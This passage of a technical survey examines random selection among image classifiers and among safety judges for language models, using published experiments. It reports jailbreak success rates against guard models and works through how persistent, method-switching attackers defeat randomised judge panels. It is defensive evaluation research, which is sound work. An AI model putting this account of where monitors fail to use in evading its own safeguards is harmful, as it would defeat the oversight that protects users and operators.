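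Pinot and colleagues followed their theorem with an experiment against an attacker who knew both networks and the probability of using each. They gave the first network adversarial training, then trained a second one on images altered to fool the first. The system used the second network for 20% of images. On CIFAR-10, it classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single network with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40% and 26%. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the mix was 80% accurate, compared with 83% for the single network.

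The attack in this test used the exact odds and took 100 steps per image, five times as many as the attack used in training. This was a careful evaluation by the standards of the time. Two years later, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* repeated the experiment with newly trained networks and a stronger attack.

| Images | One network with adversarial training | Random choice of two, earlier attack | Random choice of two, stronger attack |
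|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under the earlier attack, the random choice beat the single network by 11 to 16 percentage points. Under the stronger attack, it was worse than the single network on all four collections. It was also worse with all five network designs the researchers tried on CIFAR-10. They also varied the odds, the number of attack steps and the size of the allowed changes. Under the stronger attack, always using the first network gave the best result.

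The cause was the second network, which the attacker could fool on every image because it had never trained against attacks on itself. In the CIFAR-10 rerun, the system used the first network about 90% of the time, and the attacker could fool that network on 54.3% of images. On those images, aiming at the first network succeeds at least 90% of the time. On the other 45.7%, aiming at the second succeeds 10% of the time. The accuracy of the mix could therefore be no higher than

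0.9 × 45.7% + 0.1 × 54.3% = 46.5%.

The 61.1% measured with the earlier attack could not have been the true accuracy, so that attack must have missed many successful changes. If every image that could fool the first network could also fool both at once, the accuracy would be 0.9 × 45.7%, or about 41%. The stronger attack left 40.7%, so the second network seems to have added almost no protection. By the same calculation, if the second network in the original experiment was equally weak, the mix could not have scored above about 45%, but the published figure was 55%.

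Changing the probabilities of choosing each network would not have made the defence work. By the two-classifier theorem, if the attacker can always fool the second network, any useful mix has an accuracy of at most 50%. Two of the five single networks in the CIFAR-10 rerun already scored above 50%, and the other three could have gained at most 4.3 points.

The paper also tested three networks from DVERGE, a training method meant to reduce transfer. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly when the attack targeted one of the others, but none when the attack targeted it. A defender choosing among the networks with equal odds would expect an accuracy of about (0% + 87% + 87%)/3 = 58%, based on a payoff table like the one in *MTDeep*. The earlier attack on the mix reduced accuracy to 43.4%, and the stronger one reduced it to 14.9%. Attacks built for one network rarely worked on another,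 but an attacker who tried to fool several at once usually could.

### Training networks for random selection

Dbouk and Shanbhag used this failure to design BARRE, a method for training networks that the defender will choose between at random. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the one before it. It then trains on images altered to fool the current mix, including the new network itself, which is the main difference from the earlier method. BARRE also updates the selection odds during training.

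They tested BARRE with the stronger attack, slightly improved for the case where each network is equally likely to be chosen. The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-20, a small network design. Every system in the table runs one network per image.

| System | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| One network with adversarial training | 41.99% | 73.18% |
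| Random choice among five separately trained networks | 45.77% | 73.90% |
| Random choice among five networks trained to vote together (MRBoost) | 46.66% | 75.89% |
| Random choice among five BARRE networks | 47.35% | 76.28% |

BARRE gained 5.4 percentage points over the single network. Adversarially training five networks from different random starting points and choosing randomly among them with the best probabilities gave about 3.8 of those points. The special training method added the other 1.6. Random selection can therefore help with fairly ordinary networks, as long as each one resists attacks aimed at it.

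The improvement was similar for larger networks. Accuracy under attack rose from 46.2% to 49.9% with MobileNetV1, and from 48.7% to 52.1% with four ResNet-18 networks. Unlike the earlier defence, BARRE also made the system slightly more accurate on unaltered images.

Dbouk and Shanbhag then compared BARRE with a deterministic ensemble, which runs all the MRBoost networks on every image and averages their scores. With four ResNet-20 networks, BARRE scored 46.44% and the ensemble 46.34%, but BARRE needed 81 million operations per image, compared with 324 million for the ensemble. With two or three networks, the ensemble was ahead by 0.2 to 0.7 points in every design they tested, and with four the two methods were nearly equal.

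Five BARRE networks also scored higher under attack than one bigger network. The bigger network, a MobileNetV1, scored 46.2% and needs 312 million operations, while the five BARRE networks need 81 million.

These figures cover one attempt per image, so they don't show how well BARRE would resist the persistent attackers that Lucas and colleagues describe. Even on the first attempt, BARRE misclassified about half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledge that practical results remain well short of what their theory allows.

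### Mixing whole defences

In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (journal version 2025), Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues apply random selection to existing image defences. Other researchers had already defeated each of these defences with a tailored attack, but an attack that beat one often failed against another. Rathbun's team therefore set up a game in which the attacker and defender each choose randomly among their options, and compute the equilibrium.

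They also designed attacks on combinations of defences, including systems that vote and systems that alter the input at random. Such attacks are necessary because a single attack can beat several defences together even when attacks made against one defence rarely work on another, as the DVERGE result showed.

### What a fair test includes

These experiments suggest the following rules for testing a randomised defence:

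1. The attacker should know every network, every step that alters the input and the exact selection odds. Otherwise, the test may measure the value of keeping the design secret, as it did for Sharad and colleagues' first attacker.

2. The tester should attack each network separately and publish the results. For the defence by Pinot and colleagues, this would have exposed the second network immediately. The separate results also limit how accurate the mix can be, and a score above that limit proves that the attack on the mix is too weak.

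3. The main attack should target the whole mix at its actual odds. Measuring how well attacks on single networks transfer is not enough.

4. The tester should use several kinds of attack, including some that played no part in training the networks or setting the odds. Giving an attack more effort should also make it more successful. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, the earlier attack left an accuracy of 61.1% in its basic form and 62.95% with ten random restarts, a sign that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

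5. If the panel is small, the tester should run each altered input through every network and weight the verdicts by the odds. This gives the exact average for those inputs, without the noise that random draws would add.

6. The comparison should include the best network alone, equal odds, a fixed vote over the same networks and a single larger network that uses as much computation. Dbouk and Shanbhag made most of these comparisons. For spam filters and other detectors, all the systems should also have the same false alarm rate, as they did in the tests by Rota Bulò and colleagues.

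7. The results should show how often attackers succeed after one attempt and after many.

8. The test needs enough attacked inputs to support its conclusion. If an attack fools a network on 4 of 20 images, as one did in *MTDeep*, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

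## Evidence from safety judges for language models

No published study appears to have chosen a language model's safety judges at random and tested the result against an adaptive attacker, so the evidence on language models is indirect. It comes from experiments that ran several judges on the same attacks or combined their verdicts by a fixed rule. These results allow a rough estimate of how well a random choice would have worked. Experiments in which the attacker adapted to the defence deserve the most weight, because adaptive attackers have repeatedly broken published defences that withstood fixed attacks.

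### Seven safeguards and two attackers

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chatbot model from 2023 with weak safety training. Five can block a message. A likelihood filter looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and a token-anomaly check looks for odd surface patterns. Two probes read the chatbot's internal state, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. The fifth is a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The other two change what the chatbot receives. A priming prompt adds instructions that encourage refusal, and a perturbation aggregator, taken from SmoothLLM, makes random changes to copies of the prompt.

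They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests, three times each. They used the two attacks described earlier: a genetic search over stock sentences and a language model that rewrites its own prompts. The genetic search ran for 30 generations, starting from prompts that already worked on the unprotected chatbot, and checked candidates against the safeguard as it went. The rewriting model tried a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

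| Safeguard | Genetic search succeeds | Rewriting model succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

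Simpler tests would have made the likelihood filter and the middle-layer probe look effective. The filter blocked every prompt with a known adversarial suffix, and the probe blocked 89 of 100 unaltered harmful requests, but neither blocked any of the prompts produced by the genetic search.

An automated grader decided whether each answer was harmful. It gave different verdicts on 4.7% of repeated pairs, and a human annotator who reviewed 618 mostly difficult answers judged more of them harmful than the grader did. Errors of that size can't explain the guard model's lead under the genetic search, but they make small differences between the other six unreliable.

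### Three measures of shared failure

The study measures shared failure in three ways. It compares which requests an attacker can get past each safeguard using prompts built for that safeguard. It also tests whether two safeguards miss the same prompt, and it tests attacks on several safeguards running together.

Choosing judges at random helps most when the judges are weak on the same requests but different prompts fool them. If separate attacks on two judges succeed on the same requests, the gain could be large or zero, depending on whether a single prompt can fool both.

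On separate attacks, the 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, where 1 means that the attacks succeeded on exactly the same requests. These correlations do not establish shared weaknesses, because two independent runs of the genetic search against the chatbot with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. Five pairs exceeded that figure, by at most 0.026, which is well within the noise.

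Much of the correlation arises because some harmful answers are easier to get from the chatbot than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for this, the average correlation for these 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. A service that measures how often its judges fail together should therefore run the same attack without any judges as a baseline.

For the second measure, they ran 800 finished prompts from all the searches through every safeguard. The token-anomaly check blocked 7, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786. The failures of the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe were perfectly correlated, but only because neither judge blocked any prompts, so choosing between them at random would not have blocked any either.

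### What the pairs leave for a random draw to gain

The third measure, the success rate against both judges together, is a lower limit on the success rate against random selection, whatever the odds of choosing each judge, because running both stops every attack that either one would stop alone. The next table gives the genetic search's results for the four pairs that the researchers attacked as a unit.

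| Pair | Success against the better member alone | Success against both together |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| Both probes | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Token-anomaly check and perturbation aggregator | 64.7% | 65.7% |

In every row, the floor is at least as high as the success rate against the better member. The small excess probably reflects chance and differences between searches. Choosing between the members at random, at any odds, would therefore have given no measurable benefit. The limit is exact only for the first two pairs, because the priming prompt and the aggregator change what the chatbot receives.

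Running all six safeguards other than the guard model together lowered the attacker's success rate to 57.3%, compared with 64.7% for the best of the six alone. A random draw from them could therefore have improved on the best one by about 7 percentage points at most. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests much more readily, the attacker's success rate was 6.3% against all six together and 5.3% against the best one alone.

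The cross-test of 800 prompts can also serve as a payoff table for the selection game, with eight sets of 100 prompts as the attacks. No set got past the guard model more than 3% of the time, while every set got past each of the other safeguards at least 49% of the time. The linear program's solution is therefore to always run the guard model. If the guard model is removed, the best choice is to always run the perturbation aggregator, which the most successful set gets past 64% of the time. That set gets past each of the other five safeguards even more often, so mixing any of them in would only help the attacker.

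The next table compares three ways of using all seven safeguards. The middle row is a calculation from the published figures, not a measured result.

| Design | Genetic search succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| One of the seven, with equal odds | 63% | 20% |
| All seven together | 2% | 83% |

When all seven safeguards are equally likely to be chosen, the most successful attack uses the prompts built to beat the guard model. These prompts rarely get past the guard model itself, but they get past each of the other six safeguards between 55% and 78% of the time, and one of those six is chosen in six draws out of seven.

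The full stack refused so many harmless requests partly because its members interfered with one another. It refused 23 of the 100 harmless prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. It also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts in a separate set designed to test for needless refusals. A random draw would avoid most of these refusals, but so would running only the guard model, which also stops far more attacks.

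### A new attacker changes the odds

The guard model looks less dominant against the rewriting model, which gets past it 19% of the time but past the priming prompt only 7% of the time. The priming prompt is useless against the genetic search. Each judge is therefore weak against the attack that the other handles well, as in the earlier example with two judges and two attacks.

Let the service use the guard model with probability *p* and the priming prompt otherwise. The attacks then succeed at these rates:

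genetic search: 0.03*p* + 0.75(1 − *p*) = 0.75 − 0.72*p*

rewriting model: 0.19*p* + 0.07(1 − *p*) = 0.07 + 0.12*p*

Both attacks succeed about 17% of the time when *p* is about 0.81. By this calculation, which does not appear in the study, random selection improves on always using the guard model by about two percentage points, but it raises refusals of harmless requests from 26% to about 28%.

That small gain depends on the rewriting model trying so few candidates. It succeeded only 22% of the time against the unprotected chatbot, while the genetic search tried 30 times as many candidates and succeeded 74% of the time. If a longer search got past the priming prompt as often as it got past the guard model, the service would do best to always run the guard model. Using both at once might work better than using either alone, but the researchers did not test attacks against the pair.

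### Random changes to the prompt

Of these tested safeguards, the perturbation aggregator is the most similar to random judge selection. It makes four copies of each prompt and randomly swaps 10% of the characters in each. The chatbot answers all four, and the safeguard returns one answer from the majority, whether that majority is refusals or replies. The random changes are meant to break a carefully tuned attack in most copies.

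This worked well against an attacker who didn't adapt. A fixed suffix got a harmful answer from the unprotected Vicuna 32% of the time, and the aggregator cut that to 5%. The aggregator helped much less against a genetic search aimed at it, cutting the success rate only from 74% to 65%. The search looked for prompts that worked well on average over the altered copies, much as an attacker facing random judges would look for a message that does so over the draws. Experiments with randomised image defences followed the same pattern.

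The aggregator may have made the attack more effective on Llama-2. Prompts built against the aggregator succeeded 53% of the time with it and 42% without it, although a difference of that size could be chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that random changes to the text can disrupt both the attack and the model's tendency to refuse. Random judge selection avoids this risk because it doesn't change the text. The aggregator also has the chatbot write four answers to every request, and it raised refusals of harmless prompts on Vicuna from 8% to 20%.

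### Averaging and voting

Adding judges can also make a panel worse. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested judges for Singapore's public service chatbots on 770 harmless requests and 159 attacks. Most of the harmless requests were chosen to be realistic, and some look like attacks. An automated system had developed the attacks against the chatbots. The table gives result counts for four of the judges, calculated from the published precision and recall.

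| Judge | Attacks caught, out of 159 | Harmless requests flagged, out of 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 25 | 37 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 117 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 138 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 146 | 37 |

The Gemini models are general-purpose language models. The researchers prompted them to ignore any fictional or academic framing, classify the underlying request, and question their first verdict before giving a final one.

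They then ran judges in parallel and took a weighted average of their scores. They searched for the weights and threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A few pairs did slightly better than a single judge, but performance often fell as they added more models.

Random selection can fail in a similar way if the service gives every judge equal odds. Choosing between Prompt Guard and Gemini 3 Flash by coin toss would catch about 86 of the 159 attacks and flag 37 harmless requests on average, while Gemini 3 Flash alone catches 146 attacks and also flags 37 harmless requests. Optimising the odds would set Prompt Guard's probability to zero. With optimised odds, adding a judge can never make random selection perform worse on the attacks used to set those odds, but it can on new attacks.

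Voting among copies of one model changed little in another test. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) compared single judges with groups of voting agents on answers from nine attack methods, labelled by three people. With Llama-3-70B, voting lowered the share of harmful answers caught from 73.9% to 69.9% and the false alarm rate from 21.0% to 18.6%. With GPT-OSS-20B, it raised the share caught from 78.6% to 80.6% and the false alarm rate from 21.0% to 23.6%. In both cases, voting reduced one kind of error and increased the other, as changing the threshold would. Copies of one model probably share most of its weaknesses, so choosing randomly among them would add little uncertainty for an attacker.

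*CourtGuard* reports detection rates for ready-made guard models ranging from 3.5% for one version of ShieldGemma to 94.2% for WildGuard. These rates pool all nine attack methods, but setting selection odds requires a separate rate for each judge and attack. With only pooled rates, the linear program treats the attacks as one and always picks the judge with the highest detection rate.

### Fixed combinations of guards

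Luo and Han (2026) report those separate rates in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They began with 19 attacks and 15 defences, picked five attacks that worked well on unprotected models, and tried them on 100 harmful requests against single defences and combinations. Combinations of guards follow the any-flag rule. Luo and Han count an attack on a request as successful if any attempt works, with a limit of 5 to 80 attempts depending on the attack.

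Prompt Guard caught only 25 attacks in the Singapore test but was useful here. Version 2 stopped every attempt by two of the five attacks, though it let another through on at least 94% of requests. A judge with a poor average can therefore still be worth including on a panel.

On average across the five attacks and two chatbots, Prompt Guard reduced the attacks' success by 54.0% and WildGuard by 79.9%. The two together reduced it by 86.7%, and adding gpt-oss-safeguard raised the reduction to 94.2%. The three guards together added 0.27 seconds to the average response and lowered a standard score for answer quality by 9.9%. WildGuard alone lowered that score by 9.6%.

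These guards complemented one another much better than the safeguards around Vicuna did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, partly because several of these guards are strong on their own. Another difference is that Luo and Han did not adapt their attacks to the guards, which makes any combination look better.

Their most secure recommendation uses two guards on the prompt, a reminder to the chatbot to behave responsibly and three guards on the response. It reduced attack success by 97.4% and added 2.16 seconds. On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the three recommended combinations reduced attack success by 85% to 100%. The combinations also refused 1.2% to 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts, none of which the models refused on their own. The researchers did not test SmoothLLM against attacks because they kept only the four single prompt changes that best preserved answer quality.

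### Selection odds from published results

The CASCADE results can be used to calculate selection odds for real guards. Suppose a service has two pairs of guards. The input pair, Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard, reads the prompt. The output pair, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, reads the prompt and the response together. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded against Vicuna.

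| Attack | Input pair | Output pair | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0% | 4% | 3% |
| DSN | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| SequentialBreak | 19% | 56% | 20% |
| ReNeLLM | 48% | 11% | 4% |

Only the last two attacks matter for the odds. SequentialBreak hides the harmful request in a longer sequence, such as a bank of questions, and does best against the output pair. ReNeLLM has a language model rewrite the request and does best against the input pair. If the service draws the input pair with probability *p*, the success rates in percent are:

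SequentialBreak: 19*p* + 56(1 − *p*) = 56 − 37*p*

ReNeLLM: 48*p* + 11(1 − *p*) = 11 + 37*p*

The two success rates are equal when *p* = 45/74, or about 0.61. Both attacks then succeed on 33.5% of requests, and the other three succeed on less than 13%. The 33.5% is calculated from Luo and Han's figures, because they did not test a random draw. The most successful attack gets through on 48% of requests if the input pair always runs, and on 20% if both pairs always run. With GPT-3.5 as the chatbot, the best value of *p* is almost the same, and the corresponding rates are 34% for the random draw, 50% for the input pair and 16% for both pairs.

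The random draw would add about 0.19 seconds to the average response, compared with 0.48 seconds for running both pairs. But checking the prompt with a fixed group of three guards, Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, gives better protection for a similar delay of 0.27 seconds. With this group, at most 16% of attacks succeed on Vicuna and 26% on GPT-3.5. It also needs less memory, because a service that draws between the two pairs has to keep all four guards loaded. However, it lowers the answer-quality score more, by 9.9%, compared with 7.0% for the input pair and 7.4% for the output pair.

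### Why the calculated gain is too high

The calculation assumes that an attacker may try SequentialBreak 36 times or ReNeLLM 80 times on a request but never switches between them. An attacker that persistent would probably use both methods. The calculation also assumes that the service keeps the same pair of judges for all those attempts.

In that case, the attacker gets at least 48% of requests past the input pair and at least 56% past the output pair. At the calculated odds, that comes to at least 51% overall. The attacker no longer has to guess which pair is in use, so the success rate against the random draw is the weighted average of the rates against the two pairs, which can't be lower than the rate against the better pair.

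Drawing a new pair for every attempt doesn't solve the problem. The output pair would check about 39% of attempts, so 92 attempts with SequentialBreak would include an average of 36 against that pair, the same number that the 56% figure is based on. The attacker could succeed on roughly 56% of requests without learning which pair was in use, which is worse for the service than always running the input pair against the attacks in the table. The 33.5% figure could hold only if the service cut attackers off before they could change methods, and with fewer attempts all the rates in the table would be different.

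The choice of attacks also makes the random draw look better than it is. Luo and Han picked the five attacks for their success against unprotected models, which they acknowledge may miss attacks aimed at particular defences. None of the five was built to get past both pairs with one prompt. If an attacker found a method that got past each pair on 45% of requests, the value of the game would be at least 45% whatever the odds, and most of the gain over the input pair's 48% would disappear.
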